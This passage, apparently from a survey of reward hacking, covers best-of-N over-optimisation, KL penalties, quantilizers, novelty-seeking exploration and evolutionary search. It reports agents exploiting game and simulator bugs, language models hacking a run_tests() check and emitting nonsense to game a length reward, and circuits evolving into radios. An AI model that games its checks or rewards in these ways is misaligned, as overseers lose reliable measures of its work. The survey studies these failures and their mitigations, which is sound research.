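Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) go further in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, stating that true quality either moves in one direction as N grows or has a single turning point. This is only true under an extra condition on how quality varies with the score. For example, suppose an answer is good if it scores between the 50th and 70th percentiles or in the top 0.1 percent, and bad otherwise. Best-of-N then returns a good answer 20 percent of the time for N = 1, 24 percent for N = 2, 4 percent for N = 10 and 63 percent for N = 1,000. So even after quality has fallen, more search can raise it again.

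Their remedy, soft best-of-N, is useful either way. It draws N answers and picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. In a test where the proxy was wrong only about its top 5 percent of answers, a well-tuned version achieved about 10 percent higher true quality than ordinary best-of-N with roughly 50 or more samples. The tuning requires some true scores. Huang and colleagues instead sample in a way that penalises large increases in any answer's probability. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their method kept its accuracy at values of N where best-of-N got worse. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports that best-of-N's accuracy on GSM8K rises and then falls as N grows, and that it improves steadily with the paper's own correction.

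How much search a score can withstand also depends on the data used to train it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and N up to 8,192. They varied the number of comparisons *M* used to train the proxy from 600 to 300,000. In their theory, the achievable gain grows as the square root of log *M* or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller, so the KL divergence should increase only in proportion to log *M*. Extra data therefore adds little, since 500 times as much raises √log *M* by about 40 percent. The measured peaks fitted √log *M* well (R² of 0.99 for the smallest proxy) and clearly ruled out growth in proportion to *M* or √*M*. For the smallest proxy, log *M* fitted almost as well as √log *M*.

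### Best-of-N on a robot

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) could control whether the score was flawed. A fixed model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements for a simulated robot arm. A second simulator predicted the outcome of each sequence and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers introduced errors only into this second simulator, for example by adding noise to the positions of objects.

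With an accurate simulator, going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8 to 49.8 percent and cut safety violations from 10.3 to 4.5 percent. With the flawed simulators, more search still helped on average, but safe completions rose only to 47.0 percent, about half the gain, and violations fell only to 9.1 percent.

Some tasks did get worse. In one group of tasks near simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82 to 70 percent between N = 30 and N = 75. The researchers singled out this group because it showed the effect, and it had only 50 episodes per setting. Stronger evidence comes from a test that reused the same situations and candidates and rejected every action that the simulator predicted to be unsafe. The number of decisions that still chose an unsafe action rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. A little of the rise may come from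 situations in which none of the first 5 candidates looked safe, because the 5-candidate count leaves those out. Filtering on the simulator's predictions can't remove these unsafe actions, because the simulator wrongly predicts that they are safe.

### What a KL penalty does

Many training runs penalise the model for moving away from the starting model. They maximise the average score minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting model, where λ is the strength of the penalty. The exact solution multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by e^(score/λ), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

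Suppose an exploit starts with a 0.1 percent share and scores 1, while everything else scores 0. When the penalty λ is 0.5, the exploit's share in the solution is 0.7 percent. Lowering λ to 0.2 raises that share to 13 percent, and lowering λ to 0.1 raises it to 96 percent.

The result is very different when honest answers score as high as exploits. If 30 percent of the starting answers are honest and also score 1, the solution multiplies honest answers and exploits by the same factor, so honest answers stay 300 times as common for every λ. The penalty therefore protects most on problems the model can already solve. Real training only approximates this solution, so the ratio may drift.

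In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked no better than stopping training early. With or without it, the gold score depended only on the KL divergence a run had reached, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found a similar trade-off with the run_tests() loophole. Without regularisation, hacking reached 49.8 percent of answers. A stronger KL penalty suppressed it, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's, so the penalty had also blocked most of the useful learning. The paper's own regularisation method suppressed hacking and kept the gain in accuracy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also reports better results than with a KL penalty. Its method steers training towards solutions where small changes to the model barely affect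 the objective, because the reward model tends to be more accurate there.

The KL penalty can fail completely if the score occasionally contains enormous errors. Raising an exploit's share of answers from one in a million to 1 percent increases the KL divergence by only 0.08 nats. If the exploit scores a million points, the average score rises by about 10,000, while 99 percent of answers stay ordinary. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than exponentially, some policies reach arbitrarily high scores under a KL penalty but are no better than the starting model. When errors are light-tailed, weakening the penalty leads to real improvement. The reward models they examined looked light-tailed. A pass-or-fail test can't have this problem because its score has a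 maximum.

Huang and colleagues' method instead penalizes the square of the change in probability (the χ²-divergence). The penalty for the same shift from one in a million to 1 percent is about 50, compared with 0.08 under KL divergence, so a rare answer has to be far better before the search can make it much more likely.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which starts from a distribution of actions that the designers trust, such as what a competent person might do. It ranks the actions by measured score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random, in the original proportions. This limits how much more likely any action can become than it was in the trusted distribution.

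Every action it keeps becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before, and every other action becomes impossible. For any harm that is never negative, therefore,

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm under the trusted distribution.

The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful or why.

Suppose a trusted trader would choose among 10,000 plans with equal probability, and one of them crashes the market and does $10 million of damage. The trader's expected damage is $1,000. If the crash also makes the most money, a system that maximises profit chooses it every time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 chooses among the 100 most profitable plans, so it causes the crash 1 percent of the time and its expected damage is $100,000. The average plan it picks is at about the 99.5th percentile for profit.

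Best-of-100 has nearly the same risk, since it makes no plan more than 100 times as likely, and its average pick is at about the 99th percentile. The two methods differ with more computing power. Best-of-N with a million samples would find the crash almost every time. A quantilizer that draws a million samples, keeps the best 10,000 and picks one at random still has a risk of about 1 percent. More samples make the quantilizer's ranking more precise without increasing the optimisation pressure.

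The guarantee is weaker when the trusted distribution contains more hacks. If designers trusted the untrained Qwen3-4B, which hacks in 0.09 percent of its answers, *q* = 0.01 would limit hacks to 9 percent of answers, while *q* = 0.0009 would allow every answer to be a hack. The limit also weakens if a system quantilizes each step separately. With *q* = 0.5 at each of ten steps, a particular sequence can become 1,024 times as likely as under the trusted distribution.

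Nobody has a general rule for choosing *q*. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which applies quantilizing to agents whose reward signal is unreliable, leaves the threshold to the designer and lists automatic adjustment as an open problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that designers may be tempted to keep tightening the threshold because performance seems to improve, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly without warning. It adds that a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep quantilizing when it modifies itself or builds another agent.

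## Random exploration and novelty seeking

Best-of-N sampling starts from a model that already gives sensible answers. Many learning agents start without one, so they have to find a good action by chance before training can reinforce it. In undirected exploration, an agent picks every action at random or adds noise to its current choices. Under the ε-greedy rule, a common way to add noise, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it rates highest.

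### What chance can reach

Random exploration is more likely to find exploits that are short or can be triggered in many ways than those that need a long, exact sequence of actions. Suppose an exploit takes 10 specific actions in a row and the agent has four choices at each step. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, so a random attempt succeeds about once in a million tries, and the agent needs about 727,000 attempts to have an even chance of finding the exploit. An exploit of five actions turns up about once in 1,024 attempts, and one of 20 actions about once in a trillion. If 1,000 different ten-action sequences all trigger the exploit, a random attempt succeeds about once in 1,049 tries.

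Noise also spoils sequences that the agent already knows, a problem that *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) calls derailment. If 5 percent of actions go wrong and any mistake ruins the attempt, an agent completes a familiar ten-step sequence about 60 percent of the time and a familiar 200-step sequence about once in 28,500 attempts.

The kind of randomness affects which action sequences are likely. The Atari agent in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) repeated its previous action 95 percent of the time so that it would explore in a consistent direction. If the four-choice agent did this and otherwise picked at random from all four actions, it would take a given action ten times in a row in 18 percent of attempts, instead of once in a million. A given ten-step sequence that switches action at every step would come up about twice in a billion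 billion attempts.

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game, is a standard test of exploration. To earn its first points, an agent has to get down two ladders, across a pole and a platform, past an enemy and up another ladder to a key. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites a result in which DQN, a reinforcement learning method, scored zero after 200 million frames with ε-greedy noise. An agent that can't reach the first key also can't find any exploit that lies beyond it.

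### Rewards for partial steps

Reinforcement helps random exploration find longer sequences when the score rewards partial progress. If the agent in the ten-step example were rewarded for each correct action and immediately learned to repeat it, each step would take about four tries and the whole sequence about 40. A single reward at the halfway point would bring the total to about 2,000. Real agents need many repetitions to learn each step, but they still need far fewer tries with partial rewards than without them, whether the steps lead to the intended solution or to an exploit.

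The StarCraft agents that let enemy shields regenerate probably learned their exploit in stages. By default, *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) rewards damaging enemies, killing them and winning the battle. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, to fight five Zealots, which are much stronger at close range. The Stalkers can win by repeatedly shooting and retreating. In an example run, the agents soon won almost every battle. Later, their average reward rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable. The paper infers that they had learned to keep enemies alive so that they could damage the regenerated shields again. Doing this safely presumably requires the same skill at shooting and retreating, so the intended solution was probably a step towards the exploit.

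The benchmark also offers a sparse reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which gives no reward for damaging shields. But the agents that handed their battles to the game's built-in AI had trained without intermediate rewards, so dropping the partial rewards removed one exploit and left another that was easy to reach.

### Hide-and-seek

Partial steps can also come from an opponent. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents with a reward that depended on whether the seekers could see any hider. The agents received no reward for touching the boxes and ramps, but the two teams still developed a series of strategies, each of which made the next one worth learning.

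| Behaviour | Approximate episodes before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Hiders build forts from boxes | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to climb into the forts | 100 million |
| Hiders drag the ramps to the edge and lock them there | 110 million |
| Seekers "surf" into the forts on top of boxes | 380 million |

Box surfing exploits a flaw in how the simulator moves agents. An agent can move itself even when it isn't touching the ground, and if it is holding the box beneath it, the box moves too. A seeker has to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box, grab it, ride it to the fort and jump in. Random actions would almost never produce this sequence, but the seekers already knew how to move objects and climb ramps by the time the hiders learned to lock the ramps far from the forts. Until then, the seekers had little reason to surf, since carrying a ramp to the fort was simpler.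 Surfing still took about 270 million more episodes to appear.

The hiders then learned to lock every box before building their fort, which countered the exploit without the researchers changing anything. But teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock them all.

Hiders also learned to get rid of the ramps. Dharna and colleagues report that hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, and the physics engine let it pass through the wall. Baker and colleagues give timings only for the main strategies, which don't include this trick, so we don't know how many episodes it took to appear.

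In a variant of the game, hiders had to protect food from seekers. They learned to use the preparation phase, when seekers can't move, to push the seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build large forts around the food. Learning the trick took about 70 billion samples of experience when hiders were penalized for being near the walls after the preparation phase. It took half as many samples without the penalty and twice as many when the penalty applied throughout. The penalties also changed the details of the trick, but they didn't prevent it.

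### Rewarding the unfamiliar

Designers who want to avoid rewarding intermediate steps can reward novelty instead. The agent then maximises

task reward + β × novelty bonus,

where β sets the weight of the bonus. The simplest bonus counts visits. If it is 1/√*n* on the *n*th visit to a state, it falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth. The agent thus earns something for reaching a new room even if the game awards no points there, and training reinforces the actions that led to it. One long search becomes a series of shorter ones.

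Counting fails when almost every camera image or game screen is slightly different, so other methods estimate familiarity. Some use the error of a network that predicts what the agent will see next. In random network distillation (RND), one network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a set of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The second network predicts accurately for observations like those it has trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar observation.

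A novelty bonus can greatly increase how much of an environment an agent explores. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), an agent with a novelty bonus visited 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge in 50 million frames, while the same kind of agent without one visited two.

The behavior that novelty seeking produces depends on what counts as new. Baker and colleagues also trained agents in the hide-and-seek world with a novelty bonus as their only reward. The agents moved boxes most when the bonus counted only the boxes' positions on the floor. They moved them much less when it also counted rotation and speed, or everything the agents could observe. A more detailed description gives agents far more ways to find something new, and most of them are uninteresting.

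### Flowers, water and the noisy TV

A novelty bonus is part of the measured score and introduces its own exploits. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, a long adventure game in which tens of thousands of actions may pass between important rewards. He stored shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen and gave it a reward whenever the current screen differed enough from all of them. This quickly got the agent out of the first room. Once outside, it stayed in one part of the starting town that had animated flowers, moving water and walking people. These kept combining into new screens, so the agent could earn rewards more easily there than by finding new places.

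Five elements with four independent positions each would give 4⁵ = 1,024 different screens without the player taking a step. Whidden solved the problem by raising the threshold for novelty, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. Dharna and colleagues note that an agent given only a description such as "flowers are present" would not have had this problem, though it might have found other ways to generate novelty.

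Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after a thought experiment about a television that changes channels at random. If the bonus is the squared error in predicting a quantity, it falls towards zero as the agent learns to predict that quantity. But if the quantity is random noise with variance σ², even the best prediction has an average squared error of σ², so the bonus never runs out. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by adding a television to a maze, along with an action that changed the channel, and confirmed that randomness can be a problem for curious agents.

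*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) dates both the noisy TV problem and its first proposed solution to 1991. That solution rewards the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. Noise never becomes more predictable, so it should yield no reward in the long run. Another solution measures prediction error only in features that the agent can affect, so the agent ignores a television that changes by itself. If the agent has a remote control, however, the noise depends on its actions and attracts the agent again.

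RND only partly avoids the problem it was meant to solve. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the RND bonus was highest when the agent looked at the noisy television. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) added a random reading to one room of a four-room maze. An RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in that room as an agent that trained to reach a given goal. The RND agent visited 91 percent of all possible states, compared with 36 percent for the other agent, but many of these states differed only in the random reading, so high coverage was a misleading sign of good exploration. Success at the task fell by similar amounts, about 11 percent for RND and 8 percent for the other method, so the distraction did limited harm in this small maze.

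More recent methods reduce the attraction of random events but don't always remove it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), which returns to the idea of rewarding learning progress, tested an earlier noise-resistant method called AMA. AMA's bonus fell to zero for both predictable and random events, but only after about 400 steps, and an agent might favour the random ones until then.

### The robot that slid on its hips

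A whole way of behaving can also be novel. In simulated walking tasks, designers usually add a fall cutoff, which ends an attempt when the robot's torso drops below a set height. The cutoff saves computing time and keeps the thrashing after a fall from obscuring the value of the good steps before it.

Dharna and colleagues published an account by Batra and colleagues, who removed the cutoff from a humanoid robot's task. Their method, PPGA, collects different behaviours instead of pursuing only the best score. They used it to look for gaits with every possible share of foot contact, from always touching the ground to never touching it. They had assumed that zero contact was impossible for a walking robot. Without the cutoff, the robot immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Its feet almost never touched the ground.

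The exploit had always been possible in the simulator, but the cutoff ended every attempt before the robot could develop it. A search for unusual foot contact also directly favoured such a gait, even if it was slow at first. The account doesn't include an ordinary reward-maximising learner without the cutoff, so we can't tell how much the novelty method contributed.

### Bugs that better explorers reached

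Go-Explore seeks novelty by keeping an archive of the situations it has reached, grouping similar ones into cells. It picks a cell, favoring promising or rarely visited ones, restores the simulator to that exact point, and takes random actions from there. It adds any new cells it reaches to the archive. Because restoring the simulator involves no randomness, the random actions only have to get from one cell to the next.

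In the 2020 paper, a simulated robot arm had to place an object on one of four shelves and was rewarded only for success. Ordinary reinforcement learning found no reward in a billion frames, and a version with a count-based bonus found none in two billion. Go-Explore, using the same cells as the count-based method, found solutions for all four shelves within 20 million frames.

Go-Explore also found a bug in Montezuma's Revenge. Each level ends in a treasure room, where gems worth 1,000 points appear for a while before the game moves the player to the next level. A particular sequence of actions triggers the bug, known as the "treasure room curse", which keeps the player in the room indefinitely while new gems appear. In the 2019 experiments, 57 of 100 runs solved the first level, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring sequence used the bug. Ecoffet and colleagues had to filter out such sequences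 before training a final agent on the rest.

A few people already knew about the bug, but simpler searches had little chance of finding it. Ecoffet and colleagues report that standard methods without a novelty bonus had failed to solve the first level in up to 22 billion frames, and that RND had solved it in 10 percent of runs. Among Go-Explore runs that solved the level, 89 percent exploited the bug, so the main obstacle was probably reaching the treasure room.

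A second version of Go-Explore, which received extra information including the current level, solved about nine levels per run. It reached the treasure room more often than the first version but spent less time exploiting the bug there, because its selection rule favoured exploring from the highest level reached. In the 2020 paper by Ecoffet and colleagues, this rule divides a cell's selection weight by ten for each level it is below the highest one reached.

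A more recent search found a previously undocumented bug in the same game. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) runs many copies of the game at once and regularly replaces failed copies with the most successful one. If several have the same score, the search picks the one in the least familiar situation, as measured by RND. In the middle room of each level, the agent could jump from a rope onto a skull's platform, lose its key and receive a reward it should not have earned. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the agent could repeat this indefinitely. Mhammedi and Cohan then treated the jump as a failure, so the search would never copy it.

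Without the measure of unfamiliarity, the search never completed the first level, so novelty was necessary for general progress. Simpler methods might still have found the bug, since earlier agents had explored many rooms of the first level and might have triggered it without anybody noticing.

Game testing gives a more direct comparison. In *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021) built a map half a kilometre across, with climbable walls, lifts and deliberate bugs. Agents with a count-based bonus covered 90 percent of it in about 24 hours. Random agents, which restarted from visited places by the same rule, reached only easily accessible areas. The agents with the bonus also got into places that players should not be able to enter, in one case through a wall segment that the researchers had left without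 a collision box. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that learning agents are useful for finding exploits because their behaviour isn't guided by how people are supposed to play the game.

An agent can also reach a distant bug without seeking novelty. *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezumas Revenge* (2018) trained agents using expert play from only the first world of Montezuma's Revenge. Some of them exploited a previously unreported bug and scored up to 804,900 points. The expert play let these agents get past the long stretches without reward, as a novelty bonus or an archive also does.

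## Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search also generates candidates by chance, but it starts each round from those that scored well in the previous one. It needs only a way to make changed copies of candidates and a way to score them. Researchers have used it to design circuits, robot bodies and game-playing networks, and to repair faulty computer programs. More recently, they have used language models to write the changed copies.

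### Mutation, selection and populations

An evolutionary program stores each candidate as a list of values, such as the settings of a circuit's switches or the weights of a neural network (the numbers that determine its output). Mutations are random changes to these values.

Selection can spread an exploit quickly. Suppose the program chooses each parent by picking two candidates at random and copying the one with the higher fitness. If a share *p* of the population has the highest-scoring solution, the copy lacks it only when both picks lack it. The expected share in the next generation is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)², which is nearly 2*p* while *p* is small. At this rate, an exploit that starts in one candidate out of 200 makes up 47 percent of the population after seven generations and 72 percent after eight. Because only the order of the scores matters, the size of the exploit's lead doesn't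 affect how fast it spreads.

Mutation slows the spread because it can break the exploit. If mutation breaks the exploit in a fraction *m* of copies, the exploit's share of the population changes by a factor of about 2(1 − *m*) per generation while the exploit is rare. The share grows by 40 percent per generation when *m* is 0.3 and shrinks by 20 percent when *m* is 0.6. Many programs also copy their best few candidates unchanged, a practice called elitism, which can preserve even an exploit that mutation breaks very easily.

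Engineers usually choose parts that behave predictably and keep them from interfering with one another. Evolutionary search selects for these properties only when they affect fitness. A design that exploits stray electrical noise or a simulator's rounding error spreads as fast as a sound design with the same fitness.

### The evolved radio

The evolved radio came from an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady frequency. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell (2002) describe how Layzell tried to do this without capacitors, which normally set an oscillator's timing but are hard to build into a chip when large. He used a board with ten transistors, which a computer could connect in different ways by opening and closing electronic switches. For each candidate, the computer set the switches, waited 5 milliseconds for the measuring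 equipment to settle, and took 20 readings of the physical circuit's output over 2 milliseconds.

For outputs above 60 Hz, the fitness was

*a* + *k* × (*f*ₘᵢₙ / *f*ₘₐₓ) × (*F* − |*F* − *f*|).

Here *a* is the strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency, *F* is the target of 25,000 Hz and *k* is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest frequency reading rewards a steady signal. A circuit with an output at or below 60 Hz received a score of only *a*, so that the 50 Hz hum of the British mains would not count as oscillation.

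The term *a* was a shaping reward, like the target points in CoastRunners. Transistors oscillate only under precise conditions that random circuits almost never meet, and Layzell's early trials, which rewarded only oscillation, made no progress. Rewarding any strong output, even noise, gave evolution a starting point.

Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 percent of the target frequency. Some circuits with high fitness did not oscillate stably. An oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. These circuits were apparently amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The waves stayed stable long enough for the circuits to score well in a 2-millisecond measurement. Bird and Layzell do not report how many runs produced such circuits.

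A radio needs an aerial and an input with very high electrical resistance, and Layzell had not set out to provide either. The evolved circuits used the circuit board's metal tracks as an aerial and connected them to an open switch, which supplied the resistance. In many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage rose when somebody held a hand nearby. Layzell had guarded against mains hum but not radio waves, which shows how hard it is to block physical exploits one at a time.

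Even the working oscillators depended on their particular components and surroundings. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30 percent. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope that measured them as part of their electrical path and failed without it. These circuits could produce a signal on that bench but were unsuitable as designs to manufacture, so whether they count as exploits depends on which of the two was the intended objective.

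Bird and Layzell regard this openness to the surroundings as a strength. A simulator includes only the signals its programmers put in, so a simulated circuit could not have become a radio unless they had thought to include radio waves. Evolution in real hardware can produce inventions that nobody planned, but for the same reason it has many more possible exploits available.

### Evolution strategies and the Q\*bert bug

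An evolution strategy is a type of evolutionary search that works well with neural networks. It keeps a single set of weights, θ, and in each round tests *N* copies with small random changes. Copy *i* has the weights θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution and σ sets the size of the changes. In a common version, the program rescales the scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, calls the results *Z*ᵢ, and updates the weights:

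θ ← θ + α × (1/*N*) × Σ *Z*ᵢεᵢ

The update, with step size α, moves the weights towards changes that scored above average and away from those that scored below. For example, suppose raising a weight by σ scores 12 points and lowering it by σ scores 8. The rescaled scores are 1 and −1, so the update raises the weight by α.

Most reinforcement learning methods explore by varying individual actions. An evolution strategy instead varies the model's weights and keeps them fixed for the whole attempt, so each copy follows one consistent policy.

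Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks to play Atari games with an older variant that averages the best-scoring changes and ignores the rest. In one game, Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and completes a level by changing every cube's colour. The search found two odd ways to score. In the first, the agent waits until an enemy is next to it and jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies, which earns enough points for an extra life, so the agent can do this repeatedly.

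The other uses a bug, described in a passage from the paper that appears in Inverse's *A.I. Uses Evolutionary Algorithm to Find Previously Unknown Video Game Hack*. The agent completes the first level and then hops around, apparently at random. The game fails to move on to the second level, the platforms start to blink, and the agent quickly collects a huge number of points, nearly a million according to Silicon UK's *‘Evolutionary’ AI Tricks Classic Video Game Q\*bert Into Delivering Points Overdrive*.

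The trained network exploited the bug in only 8 of 30 test games, which differed in their starting conditions. This figure measures how reliably one network performs the exploit, not how often training discovers it. Milano and Nolfi (2022) provide some indirect evidence on discovery in *Qualitative differences between evolutionary strategies and reinforcement learning methods*. They trained ten networks on Q\*bert with a different evolution strategy, and the average score was about 3,200, so no single network can have averaged more than about 32,000. A network that earned nearly a million points in 8 of 30 games would average about 250,000, so none of the ten can have used the bug with similar success.

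### Why averaging could discourage exploits

OpenAI's version of the evolution strategy uses all *N* changes in the update, not just the best ones. As Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018) explain in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, it therefore does not maximise the score of θ itself. It maximises the average score of a cloud of networks around θ:

*J*(θ) = average of *S*(θ + σε) over the random changes ε

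An exploit that requires very precise weights works in only a few of these networks, so it adds little to the average. Suppose the score has peaks shaped like bell curves in *d* dimensions, one for each weight that matters. Averaging over the noise reduces the height at the centre of a peak from *h* to

*h* × (*w*² / (*w*² + σ²))^(*d*/2),

where *w* is the width of the peak. Let the exploit be a peak of height 100 that is as wide as the noise, and let the intended solution be a peak of height 10 that is ten times as wide. In ten dimensions, the exploit averages 100 × (1/2)⁵ = 3.1, while the intended solution averages 10 × (100/101)⁵ = 9.5. The search then prefers the intended solution, even though the exploit's best score is ten times as high. With six dimensions or fewer the exploit would win, because each extra dimension gives the noise another way to miss a narrow peak.

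Lehman, Chen and colleagues tested this preference for robust weights on simple landscapes with two adjustable values. In one, the score rises along a path that steadily narrows. A search with wide noise stopped early, one with less noise got further, and a method that follows the local slope reached the end. They also trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk. Networks from an evolution strategy were much more robust to random changes in their weights than similarly good networks from a genetic algorithm or from reinforcement learning. The preference is therefore real, but whether it prevents reward hacking depends on how robust the exploits are.

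### Exploits that survive averaging

An exploit need not be narrow. If the exploit in the ten-dimensional example were as wide as the intended solution, it would average 95, far more than the intended solution. A smaller σ also favours the exploit. With noise half as wide as the narrow peak, the exploit averages 33, more than three times as much as the intended solution.

The search also passes over a narrow exploit only if it can climb a broader peak instead. On an otherwise flat landscape, the exploit's averaged peak of 3.1 provides the only slope, and the search climbs it. This may happen when the intended task is so hard that no nearby network makes any progress on it. Wide noise can even help a search reach an exploit. In another of the two-dimensional landscapes, a gap with a score of zero separated the starting point from the higher scores. The search with wide noise crossed the gap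 because some of its samples landed on the far side.

A single lucky copy can also dominate an update. If one of 30 copies scores 100 and the other 29 score 1, the rescaled scores are 5.4 and −0.19. For *N* copies, the high score is √(*N* − 1), the same advantage that a lone success has in GRPO. The lucky copy also moves the weights about 5.4 times as far as the other 29 combined, because their effects point in random directions and mostly cancel out.

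In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used 30 copies and, in most experiments, a step size of σ/2. With these settings, the update moves the model's weights about 9 percent of the way to the lucky copy. In ten dimensions, this typically makes the next round's copies about 2.4 times as likely to land in the same spot. Several such hits could draw the search to a narrow exploit before a broader solution pulls it away. Some evolution strategies reduce this risk by replacing scores with ranks, which would lower the best copy's weight in the update from 5.4 to 1.7. Qiu and colleagues left out the ranking to keep their algorithm simple.

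### A comparison on language models

Qiu and colleagues report that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking than GRPO when both train a language model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to answer questions briefly. The reward was

−|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|,

which ignores whether the answer is right. One training question was 3 + 5, so any single character earned full marks. The obvious exploit is to give short nonsense.

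Both methods produced 30 answers per question in each of 1,000 steps. Qiu and colleagues ran every setting four times, using only two questions for training and eight for testing. The rewards below range from 0, for a difference of 2,000 characters, to 1, for no difference. The ± figures are standard deviations between runs, and the KL weight is the strength of the KL penalty.

| Method | KL weight | Reward | KL divergence | Nonsense answers |
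|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.001 | No penalty | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.0015 | No penalty | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None |

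With little or no KL penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. The evolution strategy had no penalty and reached similar rewards, but it never produced such strings. The averages for the first two rows leave out the runs with reward hacking. Even the best reward in the table, 0.919, means that answers differed from the ideal length by about 160 characters on average, presumably because a few were still very long.

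Eight runs without hacking are weak evidence that evolution strategies rarely lead to hacking. If a quarter of runs led to hacking, there would still be a 10 percent chance of seeing none in eight. The experiment also covers only one model, one reward and one simple exploit. An exploit such as rewriting run_tests() works the same way on every problem, so it may survive small changes in the weights much better than a string of odd symbols.

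The evolution strategy may have avoided the exploit because it was less likely to discover it, not because averaging kept it from spreading. Qiu and colleagues suggest that GRPO is more likely to produce a nonsense symbol by chance because it chooses every word or symbol with some randomness. During training with the evolution strategy, each copy of the model always chose the most probable one, so a symbol that the original model would produce once in a thousand tries would not appear until a change in the weights made it the model's first choice.

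One could test the two explanations by adding noise of different sizes to the weights of a model that has learned to hack and to those of an honest model. If the hacking model's score fell much faster as the noise grew, that would support the averaging argument.

Qiu and colleagues also treat the low KL divergence as a sign that the model has kept its other abilities. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found that this advantage doesn't always hold. They trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in a row, without a KL penalty for either method. On the first task, an arithmetic puzzle, the KL divergence was 0.21 nats with the evolution strategy and 0.38 with GRPO. But later training on mathematics shifted the model's chemistry answers by 0.62 nats with the evolution strategy and 0.01 with GRPO. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent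 with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3 percent with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

The evolution strategy also changed the weights about 90 times as much as GRPO did. Most of this movement is random. If a weight has no effect on the score, its random changes are unrelated to *Z*ᵢ, and each update moves it by a random amount with variance α²/*N*. Over *d* weights and *T* steps, the squared length of the total change is then about

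α²*dT*/*N*.

Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075, *N* = 30 and 100 steps per task. For a model with 4 billion weights, the formula predicts a change of length 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth. The measured values were 87.3 and 173.0. An evolution strategy can therefore make large changes to a large model that are unrelated to the score.

Despite this, models with weights partway between the two final sets were about as accurate as the final models, so the two methods do not seem to have reached entirely separate solutions on these tasks. But the tasks measured ordinary accuracy, so they provide no direct evidence about exploits.

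### Robots that stood still

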